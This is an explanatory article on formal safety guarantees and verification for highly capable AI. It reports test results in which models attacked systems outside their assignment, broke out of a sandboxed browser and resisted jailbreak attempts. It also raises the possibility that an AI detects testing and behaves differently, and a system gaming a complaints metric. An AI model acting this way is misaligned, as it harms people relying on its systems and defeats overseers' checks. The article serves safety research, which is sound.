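# Formal safety guarantees for highly capable AI, and the regulation they would require

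## What is a formal safety guarantee, and what could it cover?

A formal safety guarantee for an AI system is a mathematical proof that the system meets a stated safety requirement, or a proven upper limit on the probability that it breaks the requirement. Either one holds only under assumptions, which must be stated. The idea comes from formal verification, a branch of computer science in which people prove that a fully described program or circuit meets a fully described requirement for every allowed input. Engineers have applied it to processors and flight-control software for decades.

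Some researchers want such guarantees to become a condition for building or releasing the most capable AI. The approach takes its name from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024). They argued that above some threshold of risk or capability, developers should have to show that a system is safe, as makers of aircraft and nuclear plants must, and that experiments alone are not enough to show this.

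### Testing and proof

A two-line program can return the absolute value of a whole number by flipping the sign if the number is below zero and otherwise returning it unchanged. The requirement is that the result is never negative. The program stores numbers in 32 bits, which allows 4,294,967,296 inputs, from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, and it fails on one of them. The lowest number has no positive counterpart in this range, so on ordinary hardware flipping its sign gives the same negative number back. A tester who tries a million inputs at random has about one chance in 4,300 of finding the failure.

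Someone who tries to prove the requirement splits the inputs into cases instead of testing individual ones. If the input is zero or more, the program returns it unchanged, so the result is not negative. If the input is below zero, the program returns its negation, which is positive provided that it fits into 32 bits. The proof gets stuck here because the negation of the lowest number doesn't fit, which is the bug. She can now repair the program or add the assumption that nobody will ever call it with the lowest number. Under that assumption, her two cases cover all the other inputs.

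A computer could test every possible input to a program this small in seconds. If the program took two such numbers instead of one, there would be about 18 quintillion pairs, and testing them all at a billion a second would take nearly 600 years. A language model takes text as input, and the number of possible texts is vastly larger still. Users also don't choose their inputs at random, and some look for one that breaks the system. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI and outside testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, and that users found ways around its safety precautions within a day.

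A specification is a mathematical statement of what a program must do. For a program meant to compute absolute values, "the result is never negative" is a bad specification because a program that always returns zero satisfies it. A better specification adds that the result must equal either the input or its negative. A proof shows only that the program meets its specification, and no theorem can establish that the specification captures what people wanted.

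The verifier, the procedure that does the checking, is sound if it never approves anything that violates the specification, and complete if it approves everything that satisfies it. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a verifier that rejects every program is sound. Useful verifiers are often sound but incomplete. For example, if a verifier tracks only the range of each quantity, and *x* lies between 0 and 10, it will calculate that *x* − *x* lies between −10 and 10. It will then reject a program that needs this difference to be zero, even though it always is. Such a rejection wastes some of the programmer's time, but approving a program that violates the specification could do much more harm.

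A proof certificate records a proof in enough detail for a simple program to check each step. For the absolute-value program, it would list the two cases and the fact of arithmetic that settles each. Checking a proof is easy even when finding it is very hard; Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that a checker takes a few hundred lines of human-written code. People therefore have to trust the checker, the specification and the assumptions, but they don't have to trust, or even understand, whoever found the proof. This makes proofs attractive when the prover is an AI.

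### The ladder of assurance

Proof is the top of a ladder, and most evidence about AI systems comes from the lower rungs.

| Evidence | What a buyer or regulator learns from it |
|---|---|
| Test results | How the system behaved on the inputs that somebody tried. |
| Safety case | Why the developer believes the system is acceptably safe for a given use, and what evidence each step of the argument rests on. |
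| Statistical bound | How often the system fails at most, with a stated confidence, as long as its use resembles the tests. |
| Sound probability bound | A figure that the true probability of a violation cannot exceed, if the stated assumptions hold. |
| Proof | That no allowed input leads to a violation, if the stated assumptions hold. |

A good test result can look like a formal guarantee. OpenAI built GPT-6 Cyber to find and exploit security flaws, and tested whether it would attack services outside its assignment. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó un modelo de IA que halló 81 fallas graves* (2026), the company put the model in an isolated environment where it could reach vulnerable services. Without the safety instructions that OpenAI adds in deployment, the model left those services alone in 99.93% of cases, compared with 94.49% for its predecessor. With the instructions, it left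 them alone in 100% of cases. That result covers only the trials OpenAI ran, in an environment OpenAI designed.

If a system completes a known number of trials without failing, statistics can give an upper bound on its failure rate. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver having to intervene, and conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. That "probably" is rather weak, because a car that fails once per million miles on average still has a 37% chance of covering a million miles without a failure. At 95% confidence, the bound is about three failures per million miles, and in general *n* independent trials without a failure support a bound of about 3/*n*. The bound also applies only while driving conditions stay the same. Human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars as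 they get used to them, and it would then no longer hold, even if the car's software had not changed.

Unlike a car, a sufficiently capable AI might detect that it is being tested and behave differently. More trials of the same kind would then tighten the bound without making it more accurate for the AI's behavior outside tests.

A sound probability bound comes from deduction. Suppose that a car has two kinds of sensor, that each misses a pedestrian in at most one encounter in a thousand, and that their misses are independent. Then both miss together in at most one encounter in a million, and engineers can deduce this without testing a million encounters. They call this kind of reasoning fault tree analysis. The result depends mainly on the assumption of independence. If fog blinds both sensors at once, the joint rate may be as high as one in a thousand. The result also depends on the figure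 for each sensor, and if that figure comes from testing, the uncertainty of the tests carries over to the result.

Dalrymple and colleagues also accept a weaker kind of guarantee, an estimate of the bound that converges on the correct value with more computing time. Such an estimate may still be too low when someone has to decide whether to release a system, so it is not a sound bound.

The safety case fits awkwardly on the ladder because it is an argument that can contain evidence from any of the other rungs, including proofs. It is only as strong as what the developer puts in it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, treats safety cases as an aspiration that is hard to meet with the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

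Dalrymple and colleagues use the history of bridges to argue for going beyond testing. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for theory but a weaker one for proof, since bridge engineers mostly rely on well-tested models and generous safety margins, and hardly any of them formally prove that a bridge is safe.

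### Four things a guarantee can be about

"The AI is safe" can refer to at least four different objects, and the self-driving car has all of them.

The car recognises pedestrians with a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose coefficients come from training. The network is a fully described mathematical object, so people can prove, for example, that changing the brightness of a particular photograph by less than a certain amount won't alter how the network classifies it. But they can't prove that it recognises pedestrians, because nobody has a mathematical definition of what a pedestrian looks like.

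A guarantee can also cover a single output. When the car's planning software proposes a path for the next few seconds, a separate program can check that the path keeps its distance from every obstacle on the car's map. Software written by an AI can be checked in the same way. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an AI that translates programs from the language C into Rust and supplies a proof that the two versions behave alike and that the new one lacks specified kinds of security hole. The proof holds even if nobody understands how the AI works, but each new translation needs its own proof.

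Ordinary software and hardware surround the network: the brake controller, the computer and, for a language model, the isolated environment it runs in and the locks on its servers. The easier targets, according to Dalrymple and colleagues, include a login that provably rejects anyone without the right credentials, a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that provably work only in one place or for a limited time. Proofs about these systems also depend on assumptions, and attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical properties of the hardware that the proofs had left out.

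The last kind of specification covers effects in the world, which are what most people care about. For example, it might require that the car injure nobody. It relates the system's inputs to outcomes, while the other kinds relate inputs to outputs, and it requires a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The car's world model would have to describe other drivers, weather and children running after balls, and one for a chatbot that gives medical or financial advice would have to describe a large part of human life.

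Most disagreements about whether AI can have guarantees come from mixing these objects up. An enthusiast might point to verified operating systems, which are software around an AI, and a sceptic might reply that nobody can define harm, which concerns effects in the world. Both can be right because they are talking about different objects. People make the same mistake when they assume that because it is hard to prove anything about a large network, nothing useful can be proved about a system that contains one. Engineers can state what safety means for a whole car, and sometimes reason about it formally, even though they cannot state what it would mean for the car's object detector to be correct.

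### Where "highly capable" begins

The proposals do not concern every spam filter. They concern AI above a capability threshold, and there are three common ways to draw one.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is convenient for regulation because a developer knows the figure roughly in advance and a regulator can check it against chips and electricity. But it measures the effort put into training, and developers need less compute to reach the same ability as training methods improve. A fixed threshold therefore lets through models that it was supposed to catch.

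A model's measured abilities are closer to what matters, but they are harder to establish precisely. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposed thresholds based on perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A perplexity of ten means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations, so lower is better. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has conceded that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture the gains that models make by reasoning step by step. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's published values, because they come from its own internal code.

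The remaining method is to let developers define their own categories of risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It is meant to prevent the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Models that reach the High capability level need adequate safeguards before release, and those that reach the Critical level also need them during development.

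GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, was the first to reach the upper threshold, Critical. For cybersecurity, Critical means that a model can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, or that it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra had. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on a benchmark of known vulnerabilities. Because Astra might have seen those problems in training, OpenAI also tested it on a second benchmark of 20 more recent ones, during which it found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests,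 it also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

This is strong evidence, because one working attack proves that a model can attack. The claim that a model will not attack, or will not help an attacker, covers every input, so test results are much weaker evidence for it. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to persuade it to break its rules, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulated tests that tempted the models to attack surrounding systems instead of solving their task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of runs and Astra in none. The company also uses monitors that stop suspicious activity, and warns that they will sometimes stop legitimate work. The safeguards are therefore not complete, and OpenAI does not claim that they are sound. It judges from tests that they "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm",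 but gives no proof and no numerical bound on that risk.

OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber the same rating as Astra in November 2026 and released it to a small group of vetted customers, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*. In both cases, the company that built the model also set the threshold, tested the model against it and decided that the safeguards were sufficient. The company can also change the threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

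### Two questions

Whether highly capable AI should come with formal guarantees depends on two questions that people often conflate: whether such guarantees are possible, and whether anyone would require them. The first is a question for mathematics and engineering, and the answer may differ for a network, a piece of code, a data centre and the outside world. The second concerns governments, courts, insurers and competing companies. Dalrymple and colleagues aim mainly to address the technical question, and grant that solving it is not enough unless the solutions are put into practice globally. OpenAI's November proposal would make developers demonstrate "sufficient safeguards" before passing each threshold, but InfoCom notes that it leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments might have.

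Someone can answer yes to either question and no to the other. A person may expect AI to become very good at producing proofs but expect no government to ask for them. Another may want a law that requires guarantees while doubting that any developer could supply one. If that doubt is correct, the law would amount to a ban for now.

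## How would a world model, a specification and a verifier produce a guarantee?

A proof about a program cannot by itself show that the program does no harm, because the code does not describe the roads, patients or power grids that its outputs affect. Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a way to supply that description. Their paper, whose seventeen authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark, brings together several existing research programmes.

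### Three components and a gatekeeper

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" defines a system as guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative guarantee produced by a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The specification should express how much risk society accepts, which people would ideally settle through collective deliberation. The world model should cover every future effect of the system that matters to the specification. Where modellers have to simplify, they should if possible allow more possibilities than reality does, so that simplifying may cause a needless refusal but not a missed danger. The verifier should then prove that the AI satisfies the specification in the modelled world, or quantify how well it does.

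An appendix to the paper puts this in mathematical terms:

- A policy *π* is a rule for acting. It takes everything the AI has observed and done so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- A world model *m* takes the current state of the world and an action. It gives a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the AI observes.
- A specification *ψ* assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each combination of a policy and a world model.
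- A verifier *V* calculates that number or narrows it down to a range.

The system counts as guaranteed safe if the verifier's answer lies within limits that someone has set as permissible. For example, *ψ* might be the probability that a car drives for an hour without a collision, and the law might require it to be at least 0.999999. A verifier that places *ψ* between 0.9999995 and 1 has shown that the car meets this requirement, even without finding the exact value.

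The world model gives a set of probability distributions because it has to represent two kinds of uncertainty. Statisticians call uncertainty Bayesian when it can be expressed as a single probability, as when a forecaster gives rain a 30% chance. Nobody can reliably give a single probability that a particular stranger will swerve in front of a car, and economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight. A modeller can then allow any probability in a range, such as 0 to 5%, and the verifier has to show that the system is acceptable for every value in that range.

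Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling human behaviour by setting out what a person might do, without predicting which of these things she will do. They doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both accurate and understandable, because an accurate one would amount to an AI of human-level generality.

The AI proposes an output, the verifier checks it, and a gatekeeper lets it take effect only if it passes. Alternatively, the verifier can check once, before deployment, that the AI's whole policy is acceptable. While the system runs, a monitor can compare what happens with what the world model allows. If the two disagree, the guarantee no longer applies and a backup takes over. The backup itself has to be trustworthy, because shutting a system down is not always safe, as when it controls a moving car. Operators can also let each approval expire after a fixed time, so that the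 verifier has to reason only about that period.

### A self-driving car

One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car. Its specification is a rulebook that ranks some rules above others, so avoiding a person might take priority over staying in lane. The world model is a set of traffic scenarios that describe the parts of the car outside the AI, the road, the weather, and how other road users may behave. Experts write some of these descriptions, and machine learning supplies the rest. The AI includes the neural networks that recognise objects and plan a path. There is also a backup system, which has to satisfy only a small core of the rules, but under weaker assumptions about its surroundings.

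The paper does not specify the verifier in this example, but a single rule can illustrate what it would do. Suppose the car must always be able to stop before it reaches a stationary obstacle. In the world model, the brakes engage within half a second and then slow the car by at least 5 metres per second every second. The car is travelling at 15 metres per second, or 54 km/h. It covers at most 7.5 metres before the brakes engage and at most 15²/(2 × 5) = 22.5 metres afterwards. The verifier therefore approves a path only if the next 30 metres are clear. This 30-metre requirement covers every delay up to half a second and every braking strength above the minimum, even though nobody has tested any of them.

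On ice, the brakes might slow the car by only 1.5 metres per second every second. The car then needs 82.5 metres to stop, so it will hit an obstacle 40 metres away, a distance the verifier had accepted as enough to stop in. The proof is valid, but its assumptions exclude ice. A monitor could detect that the brakes are weaker than the model allows, though perhaps only once the car is braking for the obstacle.

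Cautious assumptions about pedestrians can make the car unusable. The car takes up to 3.5 seconds to stop, and in that time someone running at 3 metres per second can cover 10.5 metres. If the world model allows for people running in any direction at any moment, the verifier will reject any plan to drive at this speed past a pavement with people on it. The engineers could assume instead that people on the pavement stay there. The car would then be usable, but the guarantee wouldn't cover a child who runs into the road.

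### The three scales

Dalrymple and colleagues rank each component by how much safety it would provide if it were built, regardless of how difficult that would be.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Learned simulator that nobody can inspect | Intuitions of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
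| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, which people test against known science | Ordinary language, as a black-box AI interprets it | Standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Test templates with randomised details |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physics | Logic in which neural networks stand for some human concepts | Automated search for failures from outside |
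| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts that AI has written and humans have audited | The same search, using the system's internal states |
| 6 | – | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | – | Everything that humans might want in any context | The same, starting where failures seem likeliest |
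| 8 | – | – | The same, with a known measure of what remains after a finite time |
| 9 | – | – | Sound upper bound on the probability of failure, including proofs that it is zero |
| 10 | – | – | The same, in a form short enough for humans to check |

Among world models, the most important change comes between levels 1 and 3. A learned simulator may predict traffic very well, but if nobody can read it, nobody can say when its predictions will fail. A causal model shows what influences what, so an expert can read it and notice that it omits ice on the road. At level 4, a proof from the laws of physics replaces the experts' judgment. Level 5 needs no world model because the required property must hold in any environment. The proof about the absolute-value program in the previous section was close to this, since it depended on nothing outside the computer. One system can mix levels, with rigorous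 models of its sensors and much looser ones of the people around it.

Designers of robots and drones already routinely use the hand-written rules at level 3 of the specification scale, such as requiring the machine to avoid collisions or stay within a safe region. At level 4, a rule can refer to pedestrians, but a neural network identifies them, so a proof covers only the pedestrians the network recognises. Levels 6 and 7 require someone to define harm.

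As a starting point, the paper defines harm using a causal model with a value attached to each outcome. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default, and if a different event would have led to a better one. Choosing the default is difficult. Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug that removes half of a patient's pain when another drug would have removed all of it. She has done no harm if the default is no treatment, but she has if the default is the usual standard of care. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that applying the definition in a complex world model would be "to put it mildly, a challenge".

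Engineers could use a proxy that is easier to measure, such as the number of complaints. But proxies that track harm in ordinary conditions tend to stop doing so once a capable system optimises for them, a problem known as Goodhart's law. For example, a system that has to keep complaints low could do so by making it hard to complain.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* requires a verifier at level 8 or above for strong guarantees. Levels 1 to 5 are forms of testing, which can find failures but cannot establish how many are left. A verifier at level 6 or 7 would eventually cover every input, but that doesn't help someone who has to decide by a deadline whether to release a system. For the program with two 32-bit inputs from the previous section, a computer that tests a billion pairs a second would cover about one pair in 7,000 in a month. An operator using a level 7 verifier knows that the search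 will finish but not how far it has got, which she would know at level 8.

She still can't tell from that how likely a failure is unless she knows something about which inputs users will supply. Level 9 addresses this directly with a sound bound on the probability of failure. At level 10, people can also follow the argument themselves, but the paper treats level 9 as sufficient for formal proofs, since a small program can check them.

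The paper's definition is looser than this requirement because it also allows the converging estimates from the previous section, which belong at levels 6 and 7. A regulator who copied the definition into law would accept evidence that is too weak for a strong guarantee by the paper's own standard.

### When the world model is wrong

Even a perfect verifier does not protect against an inaccurate world model. Dalrymple and colleagues show in a footnote how to allow for this. Suppose that the world model is wrong with a probability of at most *ε* at each step the system takes, and that the system provably satisfies its specification in the model for *n* steps. The proof carries over to reality if the model is right at all *n* steps, which has a probability of at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. The system is therefore safe with at least that probability.

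If a world model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong at each step, a proof based on it guarantees only about a 37% chance of safety over a million steps. At one in a billion, the guaranteed chance is 99.9%. A controller that acts ten times a second takes a million steps in about 28 hours, so at the higher error rate the guarantee is weak after about a day. The true chance of safety may be much higher, because many errors in a model do no damage, but the proof doesn't establish that.

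The multiplication assumes that the limit *ε* holds at each step regardless of what happened before. If it holds only on average over all possible histories, the probability is only guaranteed to be at least 1 − *nε*. This lower bound is still 99.9% for an error rate of one in a billion, but zero for one in a million.

Someone also has to determine *ε*. If the figure comes from observation, the rule from the previous section requires about three billion steps without an error to support an error rate of one in a billion at 95% confidence, which would take nine and a half years at ten steps a second. Well-tested theory can do much better for brakes and electric circuits, where engineers know why the model works and when it stops working, but nobody has a comparable theory of how people react to a chatbot.

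Observation has a further weakness when the system is a capable planner. An AI that searches for the plan with the best predicted result will favour plans whose predictions are too optimistic, including some that look good only because the model is wrong about them. The model can then be wrong far more often about the plans the AI chooses than about ordinary ones, and an *ε* measured under ordinary conditions would not bound that higher error rate.

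### Proofs down to the hardware

The car's world model rested on the assumption that its computer works as intended. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes closing this gap with proofs that extend down to the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro both later helped write the 2024 framework.

They start from software that carries a proof of its own compliance, an idea George Necula developed in the 1990s. They then add hardware that checks these proofs before it does anything. A graphics chip would not run a program without a valid proof, and a drone would not fly without one. They call the rules such a device enforces a "provable contract", and they want further contracts to govern how people may change the rules, for example by a vote.

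They illustrate this with a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, has a laboratory make it and spreads it with drones. In their scheme, the design software would reject any molecule without a proof that it is safe for humans. The computer chips would reject uncertified AI programs, and the factory would not sell chips without such checks. The DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require their own proof. Chips might also need a steady supply of cryptographic tokens, so the issuer could stop an AI by withholding them.

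The guarantee is meant to keep people safe even if the AI is an adversary. Training can make a model less inclined to do harm, but Tegmark and Omohundro consider that insufficient when people can alter open models or run them for malicious ends. In a December talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) stated the strongest form of the aim, which is that the laws of physics should make the harm impossible.

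The paper's subtitle calls this "the only path to controllable AGI", where AGI means AI with general abilities at or above the human level. The argument for that claim begins with Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. A computer is a simpler case because it has a finite number of states. If every state it can reach is safe, a complete list of those states amounts to a proof of safety. If no such proof exists, the computer can reach an unsafe state, so there is a way to make it do harm, and a sufficiently capable adversary may find it.

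This is correct for a fully described machine, but it supports much less than the paper's subtitle claims. A memory of only 300 bits has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe, so the proof that a system is safe may be too long for anyone to write down. Failing to find a proof therefore doesn't show that the system is unsafe. A review of the paper on the forum LessWrong, *provably safe ai*, pointed out that the specification may also demand more than safety requires. It does follow that without a proof nobody can be certain of withstanding a more capable adversary. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves distinguish between a world that turns out to be safe and one in which people have good reason to be confident that it is.

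The same review argued that if chips run only programs with safety proofs, nobody can use them to train a new neural network, because during training there is no proof about what the network will do. A developer would instead need to prove that nothing can escape from the training run.

Most of the hardware does not exist either. Tegmark and Omohundro list as open problems how to treat locks, motors and DNA synthesisers as computations and how to bound the resulting errors. They also want reliable sensors and proofs that a device will detect every physically possible attack. In one attack they mention, someone adds a hidden capacitor to a chip, and a rare instruction charges it little by little until it opens a back door. A proof about the chip's intended design would not cover the added capacitor.

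### Does a proof reach the physical world?

In a critique of both papers, Andrew Dickson argues that a proof holds only for a system of symbols and that no such system fully describes a physical machine. His main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck to show that internal bugs would not make the lander's software fail. They proved nothing about the physical process of landing, and they did not even prove that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer.

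About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to an analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On these figures, flawless software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%. That is a large improvement for a mission that costs billions, but it is far from guaranteeing that the rover will land.

Living things are harder to model than landers. Dickson notes that researchers at the University of Illinois in 2022 simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell, made of two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. He argues that predicting precisely what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating the whole body for years.

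Even then, the simulation would need to start from the right state. Researchers at Google who mapped about a millionth of a human brain in 2024 produced 1.4 petabytes of data, and people still had to correct the map by hand. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that do not follow from physics, and that people would have to infer these facts from data with a cautious allowance for error. Dickson replies that collecting such data is often the most difficult and expensive part of modelling, so it needs more discussion than a footnote. He also doubts that better AI will help in time, since being good at proofs does not give an AI better measurements.

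Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used library for testing software, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only moves the problem, because someone then has to convince him that the model matches the world. He would prefer researchers to spend the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking directly why it would or would not happen.

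Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this objection. They argue that any method of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world, and that with a world model they are at least written down, so regulators and the public can challenge them. This is a fair reply, but a list of threats is also written down. A formal model adds a conclusion that holds in every case the assumptions allow, including cases nobody thought to list. That is valuable for brakes, where the assumptions are few and measurable, but much less so where the assumptions are guesses about human psychology.

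The paper also argues that the most worrying AI systems would be able to carry out complicated plans reliably, and that a world predictable enough for such plans should be predictable enough for an adequate world model. But the AI's knowledge might exist only in a form that nobody can audit. An AI can also do great damage without predicting it, just as a person can start a forest fire without knowing where it will spread.

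*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes another objection, from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who suspected that a safety proof might lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories. This is the weakest of the objections. In his reply to Dickson, Omohundro cites the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that known theory already accounts for everything in ordinary experience and that the gaps concern things like black holes and the early universe. The specification can also require the system never to create conditions outside the range in which physicists have tested their theories.

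Omohundro's critics had a better point about the steps between fundamental physics and engineering. In principle, quantum theory determines how water freezes under pressure, but nobody could work out the details from the theory without experiments. Engineers make different approximations for optical fibres, friction and fluids, and often rely on measurements instead of derivations. The level 4 world model would require a proof that each approximation is sound. Such proofs would depend on bounding errors, which Tegmark and Omohundro listed as an open problem.

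A proof often doesn't have to follow events in detail, although Dickson's argument about simulating a body relies on the assumption that it does. Omohundro gives the example of a weight on a spring. Without friction, its total energy *E* stays constant, and stretching the spring by a distance *x* takes ½*kx*² of energy, where *k* is the spring's stiffness. The weight can therefore never move further than √(2*E*/*k*) from its resting position. Proving this doesn't require calculating where the weight will be at any particular moment.

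This is a good answer to Dickson for machines, because engineers can design a machine so that such a bound exists. Omohundro stresses that he and Tegmark want people to build provably safe systems, and do not expect to prove safety for whatever already exists. But the human body was not designed to be easy to verify, and nobody knows of a simple quantity that bounds what an unfamiliar virus will do to it.

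Dickson's remaining objection would apply even to a perfect world model. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that proofs could help parties who distrust each other to cooperate, since anyone can check a certificate. Dickson asks how anyone would know that the machine in use is the one the proof describes. It might contain a defect or a hidden component, and someone who uses a chatbot over the internet cannot see which program is answering. Signed software and tamper-resistant chips would help, but people would still have to trust or inspect the factory. Dalrymple and colleagues compare their certificates to the verification of nuclear treaties, which also depends on inspectors.

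### The dispute over DNA synthesis

DNA synthesisers, which make DNA to order, became the main test case in this dispute. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that the machines should not operate without a proof of safety, and that design software should reject anything not provably safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds replied that this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson's argument about simulating a human body concerned the same proposal.

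One reader complained that Dickson had attacked a stronger proposal than the one in the 2024 paper, which is only half right. Dalrymple and colleagues do give the example of a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which doesn't require simulating anybody. But the same paper also contains a much broader proposal, in which the specification would reject any sequence that someone could use to produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other substances that damage human health. The world model would describe how molecular structure relates to disease, and an AI would verify that the risk from each sequence stays below a cautious bound. Dickson quoted and criticised this broader proposal.

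The narrow version is a problem about text, because a DNA sequence can be written as a string in a four-letter alphabet and experts can list forbidden strings. The specification might be that the machine never produces a stretch of 50 letters that matches a listed pathogen in at least 45 places. Programmers can write software that compares orders with the list, and prove that it does so correctly for every possible order. The world model then has to cover the machine, including whether it makes the sequence that the software approved and whether someone can bypass the software, but it doesn't have to cover the human body.

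The list contains all the biology in the specification, and the proof cannot show that the list is complete. An AI might design a pathogen that resembles nothing on it. A customer might also order harmless-looking fragments from several suppliers and join them; researchers have assembled an infectious horsepox virus from synthetic fragments. The machine would meet its specification in both cases. The guarantee is still useful because it stops anyone from ordering a listed virus outright, however clever the AI helping them.

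The broader proposal puts a number on the uncertainty, which is more honest but not necessarily useful. A bound of one in a thousand on the chance that an approved sequence is dangerous would still allow an expected thousand dangerous sequences among a million approved orders. To get a much lower bound, biologists would have to know a great deal about sequences that nobody has ever made. Rejecting every unfamiliar sequence would also lower the bound, but then researchers could not use the machine for much of their work.

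### Which claims withstand the objections

The objections barely weaken claims about software. Programmers can fully describe a program and the inputs it may receive, and Dickson himself expects verified code to remain useful for critical infrastructure. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) has since pursued this part of the idea by having AI write programs together with their proofs. But a program that meets its own specification can still damage another system. A supporter of such proofs gave the example of a program that triggers an unknown bug by sending a series of ordinary requests to a database. To rule this out, the verifier would need a description of every other system the program might contact.

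The objections are weaker for physical devices in a controlled setting. Engineers can specify and measure what matters about a brake, a door lock or a robot arm behind a fence. The resulting guarantee is only as good as the error bound on the model, and someone has to inspect the device. The guarantee can be stronger evidence than any test, though it doesn't make harm physically impossible.

Claims about open-ended harm to people are the hardest to guarantee, because both the world model and the specification are missing. One commenter on *provably safe ai* observed that nobody can formally define even what a dog looks like in a photograph, and "do not help terrorists spread a virus" is much harder to formalise. Omohundro answered that coarse rules around dangerous technologies are enough to prevent the worst outcomes, and that people could begin with digital versions of existing rules, such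 as those for biohazard laboratories. Those rules would protect the laboratories, but they would not show that an AI with many other ways to act is safe.

Some defenders of guaranteed safe AI accept a limit of this kind. In an online discussion of the 2024 paper, one of them granted that a highly capable general-purpose chatbot could not be safe until researchers had solved the much larger problem of aligning it with human values. The same person thought the approach would most likely fail, if it did, by producing a system that did nothing, because no useful action would pass the verifier. Some narrow but valuable tasks could probably avoid this, such as building robots that install solar panels without hurting animals and speak to people only from a fixed script.

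## What has been proved about neural networks themselves?

Proving a statement that concerns only a trained neural network's inputs and outputs does not require a world model. Since 2017, researchers have proved thousands of such statements, mostly about small networks or small changes to a single input.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Many of these networks consist of units called ReLUs (rectified linear units). A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Two of them make a complete network:

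*y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), for *x* between −1 and 1.

The network's output *y* is |*x*|, but suppose the verifier has to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5 without being given this formula.

Interval arithmetic tracks only the range of each quantity. ReLU(*x*) lies between 0 and 1, and so does ReLU(−*x*), so their sum lies between 0 and 2. This range is too wide to prove the requirement because, as in the earlier example of *x* − *x*, the method ignores that both terms depend on the same *x*.

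The verifier can split the inputs at zero. If *x* lies between 0 and 1, the second unit returns 0, so *y* is at most 1. If *x* lies between −1 and 0, the first unit returns 0, and *y* is again at most 1. The two halves cover every input, which proves the requirement.

A larger network can be built from *k* copies of this one, each with its own input, by adding up their outputs. Its true maximum is *k*, and the verifier has to prove that its output never exceeds *k* + 0.5. The verifier divides the possible inputs into boxes and applies interval arithmetic to each. There are 2ᵏ corners at which every input is either −1 or 1. If a box contained two corners, at least one input would range from −1 to 1, and its copy would add 2 to the bound. Every other copy would add at least 1, so the bound would be at least *k* + 1, which is too high. Each corner therefore needs its own box. Ten copies need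 at least 1,024 boxes, and each further copy doubles that minimum.

A person would bound each copy separately, which takes two cases per copy, but this works only because the copies don't interact. In most networks, each layer feeds into the next, and nobody knows a shortcut that always works. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A violation is quick to confirm once found, but all known methods of finding one or ruling one out take exponential time in the worst case.

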